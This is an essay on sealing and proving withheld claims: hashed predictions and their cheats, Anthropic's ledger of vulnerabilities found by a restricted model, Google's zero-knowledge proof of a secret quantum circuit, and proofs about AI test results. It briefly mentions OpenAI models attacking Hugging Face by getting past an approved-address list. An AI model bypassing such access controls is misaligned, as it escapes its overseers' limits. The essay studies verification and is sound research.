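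Nearly eight years later, a reader noted that Quirrell had never revealed the text, and there is no sign that Quirrell has done so since. The same reader had seen many hashed predictions but had never seen anyone open one. The Harry Potter guess shows that people sometimes do, but the reader was still right to conclude that a correct prediction that someone eventually opens should not impress us much, because so many wrong ones stay sealed.

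### Attempts to make sealing routine

The 2022 question led one reader to start a thread for sealed predictions, which drew only a handful of comments. Later, a pseudonymous AI worker called George built a web app for sealing predictions. A user writes a public teaser, a secret claim and a date for revealing it. The app adds a random number to the claim, publishes a SHA-256 hash of the result, and reveals the claim automatically on that date. Users cannot delete a claim, so they cannot seal many versions and remove the ones that fail.

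This design handles forgotten and abandoned predictions well, but it is unsuitable for dangerous ideas about AI. The app sends each claim to a moderation service run by OpenAI before sealing it, so an AI developer would receive even the ideas a user wanted to keep from AI developers. George also acknowledged being able to decrypt claims early. The announcement received little feedback, and George planned to close the app to new users if it did not catch on.

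Researchers have used sealed texts more successfully in tests of AI. In early 2026, eleven mathematicians gave AI systems ten problems from their own research in a project called First Proof. According to Scientific American, they uploaded encrypted proofs and arranged for them to decrypt just before midnight on 13 February. Anyone testing an AI before then could be confident that it had not found the answers online. The mathematicians had no reason to keep the proofs sealed after that date, because the proofs were harmless and the problems were useful only once people could check the answers.

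In *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), AI agents forecast the probabilities of real events that people are betting on in a prediction market. Each agent publishes a hash of its forecasts plus a 32-byte random string, then reveals both after the deadline, so no agent can copy another's answers. A public blockchain records the hashes and scores, which prevents an agent's owner from quietly dropping a bad round.

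There seems to be no documented case of someone publishing a hash of a withheld argument about AI risk and later revealing the argument. Anthropic does publish hashes relating to software flaws it has not yet disclosed. *Hashmarks* proposes publishing the answers to tests of dangerous knowledge only as hashes, so that evaluators could check an AI's answer without holding a readable answer key. But software flaws and test answers are both much easier to verify than a prediction about what advanced AI will do.

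### Guessing what is inside

Although a hash function cannot be reversed, anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches the published hash. If an author hashes the single word "cats", an attacker can recover it by hashing every word in a dictionary. Ten yes-or-no forecasts in a known format are just as easy to recover, because there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible texts.

The random string prevents this because an attacker who guesses M correctly still has to find R to confirm the guess. If R consists of 22 random letters and digits, it has about 2¹³¹ possible values. This protection matters for dangerous ideas because a competitor may already have a list of candidates drawn from the author's earlier writing. Without R, the competitor could test the whole list and learn which idea the author considered worth hiding. *Hashmarks* can't fully avoid this problem because its purpose is to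 let people test answers, so it suits long, unpredictable answers better than short ones.

Even a commitment that hides its contents perfectly reveals that its author has a secret. Bostrom's warning about secrecy therefore applies, especially if the author also publishes a teaser such as "a faster way to train AI".

### Sealing every answer and opening the best

Suppose a forecaster seals all 1,024 combinations of answers to ten yes-or-no questions and publishes each hash from a different account. One combination must be entirely correct, and after the events the forecaster opens that one and ignores the other 1,023. Someone who sealed only one combination, chosen by tossing coins, would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing as well. The random strings make this cheating harder to detect, because they prevent outsiders from recognising that the hashes belong together.

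Forecasters can remedy this by publishing some information in plain text alongside the hash before the event. They should give their real name, the question, the number of predictions they have sealed on it, and the one place where they list them all. Readers can then ignore any prediction that was not on the list. A forecaster may still have other accounts, but predictions opened from them would earn no credit. Pseudonymous forecasters are harder to hold to this, because they can start several lists under different names and later promote the best. Foresight Arena has a similar weakness. It is open to any address on the Ethereum blockchain, so a developer could enter many agents and advertise only the most successful.

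Selective opening is a simpler version of the same trick. A forecaster who guesses at random on 20 yes-or-no questions will get about ten right, and can appear to have a perfect record by opening only those ten predictions. This can happen without planning, because people are keener to open their successes than their failures.

Forecasters can guard against selective opening by announcing a date on which they will open everything, and readers can count whatever stays sealed as wrong. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) describes a version for blockchain commitments in which participants pay a deposit and lose it if they fail to reveal. The deposit has to be worth more to a forecaster than hiding a bad prediction. Forecasters can also give up the choice of what to open by dividing the decryption key among several people who agree to release their parts on a set date, although those people could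 collude or take bribes to open the text early.

These remedies work less well when the sealed text is an information hazard, because it may still be dangerous on the date set for opening it. Opening it automatically would then cause harm, but if the author keeps it closed, the prediction counts as wrong even though it may have been right. MIRI faced the same problem when donors gave its private research no credit. One forum user who had posted a hash and then declined to reveal the text suggested a compromise for high-stakes cases. The author could show the text privately to someone the community trusts, who could then say publicly whether keeping it sealed was reasonable. That person could also use the hash to confirm that the text was the original, and report whether the prediction had come true.

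### One hash that fits several texts

The cheats described so far work with any hash function. If the function is weak, a forecaster can publish a single hash and still choose the prediction afterwards. *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (Kelsey and Kohno, 2006) describes an imaginary prophet who publishes a hash in early 2006 and, after the year ends, reveals a matching text that begins with the exact closing prices of all the stocks in the S&P 500.

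The attack works because many common hash functions read a text in blocks and update a short internal state after each one. If two texts bring the function to the same state and then continue identically, they end with the same hash. Two texts with the same hash are called a collision.

Before making the "prediction", the prophet takes a very large number of different states and searches for blocks that make them merge in pairs. The prophet merges the resulting states in the same way until only one is left, then publishes the hash that comes from it. Once the year is over, the prophet writes down the real prices and searches for a block that leads from the end of that text to any of the prepared states. The prophet already knows which blocks lead from there to the published hash. The prophet can disguise these extra blocks as rambling remarks about crystal balls and ancient manuscripts, so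 they need not look suspicious. Cryptopals' *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack* is a programming exercise in which the student uses this method to "predict" the scores of all 2,430 games in a baseball season.

For a hash of n bits, the work is about 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ steps, where k = (n − 5)/3. An ideal function would take about 2ⁿ steps.

| Hash function | Bits | Steps if the function were ideal | Steps with the attack |
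|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 128 | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁸⁷ |
| SHA-1 | 160 | 2¹⁶⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| SHA-256 | 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁷² |

2⁸⁷ steps is still an enormous amount of work, but the attack takes far less if the prophet can list the possible outcomes in advance. For yes-or-no questions, the prophet looks for a "yes" sentence and a "no" sentence that bring the hash function to the same state, and does this for each question in turn. After ten searches, one hash fits all 1,024 combinations of answers. The prophet no longer needs 1,024 accounts, so requiring forecasters to declare how many hashes they have published would not expose the fraud.

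A real demonstration came in November 2007, when Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the winner, and published an MD5 hash of their prediction. Further down the same page, they admitted that they had cheated by preparing twelve PDF files that each named a different winner but all had the same hash. They published ten of the files and challenged readers to work out the other two.

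They started with eight candidates and added four more after the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize was announced, without redoing the earlier work. Joining the twelve files took eleven collisions, each of which took less than two days on one PlayStation and an ordinary PC, so the computing for the whole fraud took about three weeks at most. The random-looking data that made the hashes match was in an invisible image inside each file. No file contained a trace of the other names, so a reader who saw only the winning prediction would have found nothing wrong with its contents.

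The remedy is to publish a single hash from a function for which nobody knows how to find collisions, such as SHA-256 or SHA-512. Quirrell argued in 2011 that plain text offered some protection even with MD5, because the known methods needed a random-looking section in which to hide the collision. The five steps above largely remove that protection, because they add a long random string where a collision could be hidden. Publishing hashes from several functions makes it harder to find a second text that matches them all, but one of Quirrell's readers warned that the extra hashes, especially one from a function as weak as MD5, might also help someone identify the text.

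### What a sealed argument about AI would be worth

If an author avoids all these mistakes, a commitment proves that a particular text existed by a particular date, but not that the text is true or even makes sense. Outsiders can't judge the text until the author reveals it. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that some mathematical claims are true without revealing the details, as Google did for a quantum attack that it kept secret, but nobody can yet state most arguments about AI risk precisely enough to prove them this way.

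A forecaster who opens every prediction once it is settled can build a track record, which gives outsiders some reason to trust the predictions that are still sealed. This takes many predictions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov score forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). They calculate that about 350 settled forecasts are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that an agent beats the market by 0.02 on this score, and about four times as many to detect an advantage of 0.01. Nobody will have 350 settled forecasts about AI catastrophes, so a forecaster would have to build the record on more ordinary questions, such as when an AI will pass a certain test. Skill at those questions may be little evidence of skill at judging whether a training method will end in disaster.

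In a more modest use of commitments, MIRI's researchers could have sealed a dated list of the short-term feats they thought would indicate progress, and opened it when MIRI announced the failure. Donors could then have measured the shortfall without relying on a confidential reviewer. The list might have been safe to publish even if the research was not, since a goal can often be described without explaining how to reach it.

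Commitments could also strengthen the other kinds of partial disclosure. If a developer in California published a hash of its full safety document along with the redacted one, an investigator could later confirm that nobody had altered the stored copy. Similarly, a company could publish a hash of the report it gives to a confidential reviewer. If it released the full report years later, readers would know it was the version the reviewer had seen.

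Publishing a hash doesn't help anyone find mistakes while the text is sealed. This hardly matters for a prediction about an election or a novel, because the author loses only some credit if the reasoning was bad. But if a sealed warning about an AI catastrophe is right, people needed to read it before the event, and any credit the author gets for opening it afterwards may be of no use to anyone. If the warning is wrong, the author may spend years acting on an error that a critic could have found quickly. A researcher who believes a training method is dangerous would therefore do more good by showing the argument to a few qualified people in confidence. The researcher could also publish the hash, to prove later what those people had read.

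## Anthropic's ledger of undisclosed software vulnerabilities

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to make it generally available. About 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, got access through Project Glasswing so that they could start repairing important software before similar models became common. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity. More than 99% of all the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. In May Anthropic began publishing a ledger of hashes, each of which commits the company to an unpublished description of one flaw.

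### What the public could check in April

Anthropic described a few flaws that already had fixes. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines over a network. The company also reported testing whether its models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack. Claude Opus 4.6, the earlier model that had found the flaws, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The exploits ran against a test version without the browser's sandbox, an extra layer of protection that a real attacker would also have to defeat.

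The figure of "thousands" was partly an extrapolation. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic calculated how many serious flaws it would have if the rest were similar. Outsiders could search the CVE list, a public catalogue of known flaws, but the security company VulnCheck could attribute only 40 entries to Anthropic that month, 28 of them in Firefox.

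The security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Agreement about the severity of 198 reports did not show how often the model raised false alarms, and researchers had found that similar models which catch nearly every real bug also invent plausible ones in correct code. They also said that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper public models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a flaw that someone has already described may be easier than finding it. Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but they wanted independent audits and wanted companies to be required to publish overall performance figures.

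One of Schneier's readers called the announcement marketing hype and compared it to OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. The developer Simon Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention, but expected the caution was justified this time.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Anthropic was following coordinated disclosure, the established form of embargo in computer security. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the people who maintain the software and gives them a deadline to fix it before publication. Without a deadline, maintainers could ignore the report while users remained exposed without knowing it.

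The disclosure deadline for flaws reported in 2026 was 90 days. Anthropic generally waited 45 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, because many users are slow to install updates. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadline to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Maintainers who are making progress can get another 14 days.

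The April announcement already contained 15 hashes of reports and exploits. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, but it did not give the reporting dates, so readers could not work out the deadlines. Carlini and colleagues also conceded that the files "could be empty", since a hash does not prove otherwise.

### One flaw from discovery to publication

The ledger opened on 22 May and covers open-source software. For each finding, Anthropic records the project, the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings in a document, then computes the document's SHA-3-512 hash. It publishes only the hash and a "date committed" until it reports the flaw to the maintainers, and then adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends,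 and normally publishes the document too, so that anyone can recompute the hash.

A flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went through every stage. A specially made signed email could cause OpenSSL to release memory that still belonged to the program using it. That program might then crash or, at worst, run an attacker's code. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-AYWQW7P2 · openssl/openssl* (2026) gives the dates.

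| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 March | Claude finds the flaw |
| 19 May | Anthropic enters it in its tracking system |
| 28 May | The security firm Calif, having confirmed the flaw, reports it to OpenSSL, which acknowledges it; Anthropic records its commitment |
| 8 June | OpenSSL releases a fix |
| 17 August | Anthropic opens the entry |

Anthropic and Calif took 61 days to report the flaw, and OpenSSL then fixed it in 11 days. Anthropic says human review sets the pace of the whole programme. NVD's *CVE-2026-45447* (2026) shows that OpenSSL submitted a description to the public catalogue on 9 June, more than two months before Anthropic opened its entry. Daily Security Review's *OpenSSL Patches 16 Flaws Including Heap Use-After-Free RCE Risk* credits the discovery to the cryptographer Thai Duong and Anthropic.

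### The counts in May and November

The May figures come from a copy of the dashboard published by Anthropic (2026). Coopersmith (2026) relayed the main ones to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) last updated the figures on 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
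| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Public identifiers | 88 | 733 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed rose from 6% to 12%. The increase in identifiers is harder to interpret. The May figure counted published advisories, while the November figure counts 230 CVEs and 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, including some that are not yet public. One flaw can have both a CVE and an advisory. The November figures also cover Claude models other than Mythos Preview.

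Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without a check by an outside firm. In May Anthropic said maintainers had requested all such direct reports, but by November it listed a request as only one of the reasons for them. In November it also lowered three of its totals, including the number of reports, mainly because many reports turned out to describe the same flaws as others. Anthropic explains the reductions in *About this dashboard* (2026).

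### What the hashes prove

Anthropic originally said in its *Disclosure ledger* that it published each hash "immediately as proof of possession" once an outside firm had validated the finding. By November it warned that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. Readers have to trust Anthropic for any date earlier than the hash's publication.

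Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src* (2026), for example, gives 20 March as the commitment date for a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but the hashed document contains a creation time of 14 May. Anthropic therefore appears to have computed the hash nearly eight weeks after the stated date, and long after FreeBSD had published its fix.

The OpenSSL hash has a similar problem. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic had not updated the ledger between its launch on 22 May and a bulk update in late August. If so, Anthropic published the hash dated 28 May only after OpenSSL had described the flaw, and at about the same time as the document the hash was supposed to seal. The ledger offers better evidence about entries that are still sealed, because anyone who saved the November page can later show that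 those texts existed by then.

Some hashes also commit Anthropic to very little. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) describes a way to forge digital signatures in the encryption library wolfSSL. The hashed document contains a title, basic labels and severity ratings, but the fields for a description, a location and steps to reproduce the flaw are empty. The page also includes a long technical analysis that the hash doesn't cover. Anthropic wrote at least part of that analysis after the fix, because it mentions the version of wolfSSL that fixed the flaw.

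Such a short text is also easier to guess, and the format has no separate random string to prevent guessing. An attacker would still need the exact title, the second Anthropic created the record and an eight-character code, so the practical risk is probably small.

Outsiders can't check the hash for another wolfSSL flaw, which let attackers forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Although wolfSSL fixed it in April, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) withholds the hashed document because it refers to other flaws that are still secret. Readers can be confident that this flaw was real only because wolfSSL published its own record of it.

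### Sealed entries and false alarms

The ledger does make it harder to quietly forget failures, which forecasters can do with sealed predictions. Anthropic never removes a hash, so every entry must eventually appear as opened, withdrawn or overdue. In June, Garrity (2026) used this to find ten sealed entries already past the 90-day deadline, reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*.

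After the August update, Garrity counted 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones, and questioned Anthropic's claim that outside firms confirmed more than 90% of the findings they reviewed. The counts are compatible with that claim, because Anthropic withdraws entries not only for false alarms but also when it edits the text, which changes the hash, or when someone else already knew of the flaw. But it gives no reason for withdrawing a sealed entry, so outsiders can't tell an edited report from a false alarm.

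The confirmation rate also somewhat overstates the model's performance, because it counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those in code that normally never runs. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a genuine vulnerability. Five findings are too few to estimate an overall error rate, but they show that maintainers may still have to separate vulnerabilities from false alarms and other bugs.

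Sealed entries also carry severity ratings, which readers should treat with caution. The outside firms that Anthropic engages gave exactly the same rating as Claude to 88% of 1,868 findings. They agreed less often on the most serious flaws, accepting only 170 of the 302 findings that Claude had called critical. Maintainers disagreed with Claude much more. Of the findings that both had rated when Garrity checked, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. For example, in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), Claude and the outside firm rated a flaw as high and the maintainer rated it as low. Anthropic attributes such gaps partly to project-specific rules that Claude does not see.

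### Whether the danger was real

The fixes are the best independent evidence. Maintainers have little reason to flatter Anthropic, and anyone can read the code they changed. In the sealed FreeBSD document, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic told the maintainers he was "like 99% sure" of the flaw but uneasy, because it seemed too simple for everyone to have missed for 17 years. FreeBSD developer markj confirmed in the published fix, *rpcsec_gss* (2026), that the flaw let a stranger take control of a machine by running code on it, and credited Carlini with the report. But a fix doesn't prove that Anthropic found the flaw first. Garrity identified 18 opened findings that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

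By November the 629 fixes, including those for minor flaws, still fell short of "thousands". But the larger number is plausible, because the outside firms rated about 75% of the 1,868 findings as high or critical. At that rate, about 4,500 of the 6,009 confirmed findings would be that serious, and more than 2,000 would remain even if maintainers accepted only half of those ratings. This estimate includes duplicates and other models' discoveries, so it supports the April claim but doesn't confirm it.

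The restriction depended more on how well the model could exploit flaws than on how many it could find, but the ledger contains much less evidence about exploitation. Its document format has a field for the hash of a working exploit, but the field is empty in the OpenSSL, FreeBSD and wolfSSL documents described above. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview wrote the FreeBSD exploit without human help, and that another company had exploited the same flaw with human guidance using Opus 4.6, which was already public. The flaw was clearly dangerous, but the case doesn't show how much more dangerous Mythos Preview was than a model attackers could already use. Readers also can't use the ledger to test Anthropic's claims about closed-source browsers and operating systems, because it doesn't cover that software.

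The opened entries therefore support Anthropic's claim that the model could find serious flaws in important software, but they do not show whether Anthropic needed to restrict it. To judge that, outside testers would need to run Mythos Preview and public models on the same code and count each model's successful attacks and false alarms. Other arguments about AI risk, such as a warning that a model might deceive its developers, would need even more of this kind of testing because no software maintainer can confirm them by publishing a fix.

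## Google's zero-knowledge proof of a withheld quantum attack

Unlike a hash, a zero-knowledge proof can show that a claim about secret material is true. In March 2026, researchers at Google used one to support their announcement that they had found a way for a future quantum computer to break widely used encryption with far fewer computing resources than previously thought necessary. They kept the method secret.

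### Proving something without showing it

Suppose Ann has two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Her colour-blind friend Ben suspects that they are the same colour, and Ann wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is red. Ben holds one ball in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and decides at random whether to swap them. He shows the balls again, and Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

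This convinces only Ben, since anyone watching might suspect that he and Ann agreed on the swaps beforehand. To convince the public, a prover needs random challenges that nobody chose. One solution is to compute the challenges from the secret material with a hash function, so the prover can't change the material without changing the challenges.

Google used a tool called SP1, which can prove that a public program produced a certain output from a secret input. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. The proof can show that the total was 5 without showing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

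### What Google announced

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, encrypted messages, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies. Each user has a private key and a public key computed from it, and the system is secure only if nobody can work backwards from the public key to the private one. Ordinary computers can't feasibly do this, but a large enough quantum computer could, using an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built such a machine, so researchers estimate how large it would have to be, which helps others decide how quickly to switch to encryption that resists quantum computers.

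*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of quantum memory, could break the type of key that Bitcoin uses. That is about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. If the machine had done half the work in advance, it would need about nine minutes after receiving the public key.

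These estimates depend on circuits, the sequences of operations that a quantum computer would carry out. Researchers compare circuits mainly by the number of logical qubits and Toffoli gates they need. Each logical qubit is built from hundreds of physical qubits to correct errors. Toffoli gates are resource-intensive operations that largely determine the running time.

The same team had previously published its methods for attacking RSA, another common kind of encryption. This time it withheld the details because it thought they could help attackers. It still wanted to publish its estimates, because people who overestimate the difficulty of an attack may put off preparing for it. It also worried that unsupported figures could spread groundless fear about cryptocurrencies, whose value depends on public confidence. The zero-knowledge proof was meant to support the estimates without revealing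 how the attack worked. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, said Google had engaged with the US government about the disclosure, and urged other research teams to use the same method.

### What the proof established

Most of the computation in Shor's algorithm is adding points on the elliptic curve, and Google's proof covers a circuit for this one operation. A public program took the secret circuit, computed its hash, simulated it on 9,024 inputs, compared each result with the correct answer, and counted the qubits and gates. An ordinary computer can run this simulation because the circuit uses only operations that are easy to simulate. Google proved that one secret circuit had passed with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and another with at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

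The program generated the inputs from the circuit itself, so Google couldn't pick inputs on which the circuit happened to work. If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be less than 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. Even someone who tried billions of faulty circuits would almost certainly not find one that passed. Shor's algorithm tolerates a few wrong answers, so Google didn't need to prove that the circuits were perfect.

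The proof covers only one addition, but anyone can repeat the calculation that extends it to a whole attack. The attack needs 28 additions, each with about 197,000 extra gates for looking up values in a table. The first circuit therefore needs 28 × (2,700,000 + 197,000), or about 81 million Toffoli gates, and the second about 64 million. Google had announced limits of 90 million and 70 million.

*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the consultancy Symbolic Software, examined the remaining gaps in Google's evidence. Google had not fully explained how small errors would build up over 28 additions, and the figure of 500,000 physical qubits assumed that engineers could keep error rates low in a machine far larger than any they had built. The first gap is probably minor. Even if each addition failed 1% of the time, the chance of all 28 succeeding would be roughly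 75%, and an attacker could run the algorithm again. The hardware assumption matters much more to the nine-minute estimate, and no proof about a circuit can confirm it.

Symbolic Software nevertheless advised all its clients to design new systems with quantum-resistant encryption, because switching too late could expose their secrets permanently, while switching too early would require some extra engineering. The proof gave the firm enough confidence to act on a claim whose details it could not see. The firm still objected that outsiders could only verify a claim that Google had defined, when normally they would have audited the work, and it asked other teams to reproduce the result.

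### A better proof, and a false one

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a false proof that it had a better circuit than either of Google's. The circuit supposedly needed 1,164 qubits, no Toffoli gates and 8.3 million total operations, against Google's limit of 17 million. Google's original verification code accepted the proof because Keegan Ryan, who worked at Trail of Bits, had exploited mistakes in the program that did the checking.

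One mistake was that the program did not check that every instruction in the secret circuit was valid. Ryan found that one kind of invalid instruction made the program carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program also did not check that a gate's inputs and output were different qubits, which let Ryan reset a qubit to zero and use it again. A real quantum computer can't do this with such a gate, because the operation has to be reversible. Ryan's first working forgery still needed 1,288 qubits, which exceeded the count for one of Google's circuits, so Ryan used space-saving ideas from published papers to reduce the number.

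The claim of zero Toffoli gates would have made any expert suspicious, but Ryan's method could hide any number of gates. A forged proof of a 2-million-gate attack would have looked like a plausible advance, and nobody could have told from the proof that the claim was false.

The cryptography had worked correctly. The public program had run on a secret input and accepted it, but it had not performed the check that Google described. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs don't remove the need for trust. Readers no longer have to trust a quantum expert's opinion, but they must trust a programming language, a compiler and a proof system. The proof system that Google chose also relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge its proofs.

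Google fixed the mistakes and patched its proof, and its scientific claims still held. Ryan was able to find the bugs only because Google had published the simulator it used as the checking program, along with clear instructions for using it.

### The secret lasts 63 days

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, released his own circuits, which needed similar resources to Google's. They used slightly more qubits and fewer Toffoli gates. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes how the circuits work, and he also published the code.

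Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement about a year earlier, congratulated him the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he explained that he had originally intended to publish openly, as he had with similar work, but had met resistance. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a quantum computer able to break encryption within the next few years, but he put the chance above 10%. If someone did, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their encryption in time, and publishing the circuits could help attackers more than defenders. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and he said he had been easy to persuade, partly because he had always wanted to publish one.

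Gidney and his colleagues did not expect the secret to last the year. The part of adding points that uses the most computing resources is a multiplication, and the team had already published, in a paper about a different quantum algorithm, a way to do it with fewer qubits. Anyone who read that paper and thought about elliptic curves could work out the main idea, as Schrottenloher did. To protect the circuits, Google would also have had to withhold the earlier paper, before it had any obvious reason to do so.

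Gidney described three further problems with announcing a secret in this way. The announcement attracts attention, and he thought publicity in a field as small as quantum computing could multiply the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. It also reveals to them that a solution exists, which can be the most useful clue, as Bostrom's example of the fission bomb suggests. Finally, it shows criminals and governments whom to threaten for the details. Gidney now considered the benefits negligible and wrote, "We should just publish openly."

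His view of the benefits seems right for this case. The circuits were useless to an attacker without a machine that nobody had, so secrecy would have had to last for years to prevent an attack. It lasted 63 days, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026). Ivezic argued that security teams could trust the estimates more once they had open circuits to test.

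### What outsiders did with open circuits

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later open competition in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, tried to reduce the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best entry had brought this product more than 50% below Google's. One of the organisers, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, also co-wrote Google's paper.

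The competition's task was slightly easier than a real attack because it supplied one of the two points as ordinary data. Long and colleagues therefore adapted the winning circuit to the form an attack needs, and the adapted version was correct on 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three circuits from the competition on another 100,000 inputs. A repaired circuit then had no detected failures on a separate set of 100,000.

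| Circuit for adding points | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Competition winner, adapted | 1,162 | 1.7 million |
| Repaired circuit | 1,419 | 1.4 million |

The teams count resources somewhat differently, so small gaps between figures in the table mean little. The overall improvement is still large enough to matter to defenders. Google published its estimates so that people would not overestimate the difficulty of an attack, but its figures turned out to be higher than necessary.

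While the circuits were secret, critics could attack the checking program and question Google's assumptions about hardware, but they could not test the circuits on new inputs, look for wasted gates or build on the design. Nobody has reported an error in Google's circuits, so secrecy did not protect a false claim here. However, outsiders could not improve the circuits until Schrottenloher had rediscovered the main idea. Outsiders might have started two months earlier if Google had published the circuits, though some may have joined only because the secrecy attracted publicity.

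### Theorems about secret software

Some AI safety claims could be stated as theorems. A developer might want to prove, for example, that the program controlling a model's internet access never sends a request to an address outside an approved list. Lean can check a proof of this, but the proof might reveal how the secret program works.

Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh of Stanford University built zkPi to show that someone has a valid Lean proof of a public statement while revealing little else. Boneh also co-wrote Google's paper. According to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*, zkPi handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in its main mathematical library, taking at most four and a half minutes for each.

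zkPi supports only part of the Lean language, so Wang, Li and colleagues (*microLean and macroLean*, 2026) ran a complete Lean checker inside the tool that Google had used. Proving that n + m = m + n for all natural numbers took them about 16 minutes. Without secrecy, Lean checks the same theorem in under 3 milliseconds. Much of the 16 minutes is overhead that does not grow with the theorem, so the method may be less impractical for large proofs than this comparison suggests. They cited the Trail of Bits forgery as a warning that a bug in their own checker could let someone "prove" a false theorem.

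Experts would also have to confirm that the public statement means what readers think it means, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. They would then need evidence that the developer is running the program the theorem describes. Even then, a theorem rules out only the failures that its authors thought to include. A theorem about approved addresses would not have stopped the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face if the flaw they used let them bypass the list.

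### Test results on a secret model

A developer could also use zero-knowledge proofs to report test results. It would first publish a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It would then run the model on a set of questions and prove that the committed weights produced the answers and that a stated scoring program gave them the reported score. Outsiders could then confirm that the model had failed a test of dangerous biological knowledge without seeing its weights or answers.

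In September, *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, judged that proofs of a model's computations still needed research and development. Researchers had demonstrated them on small models, but the cost was far too high for commercial use with the most advanced ones. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggested that such proofs could eventually help verify that developers were complying with limits on the pace of AI development.

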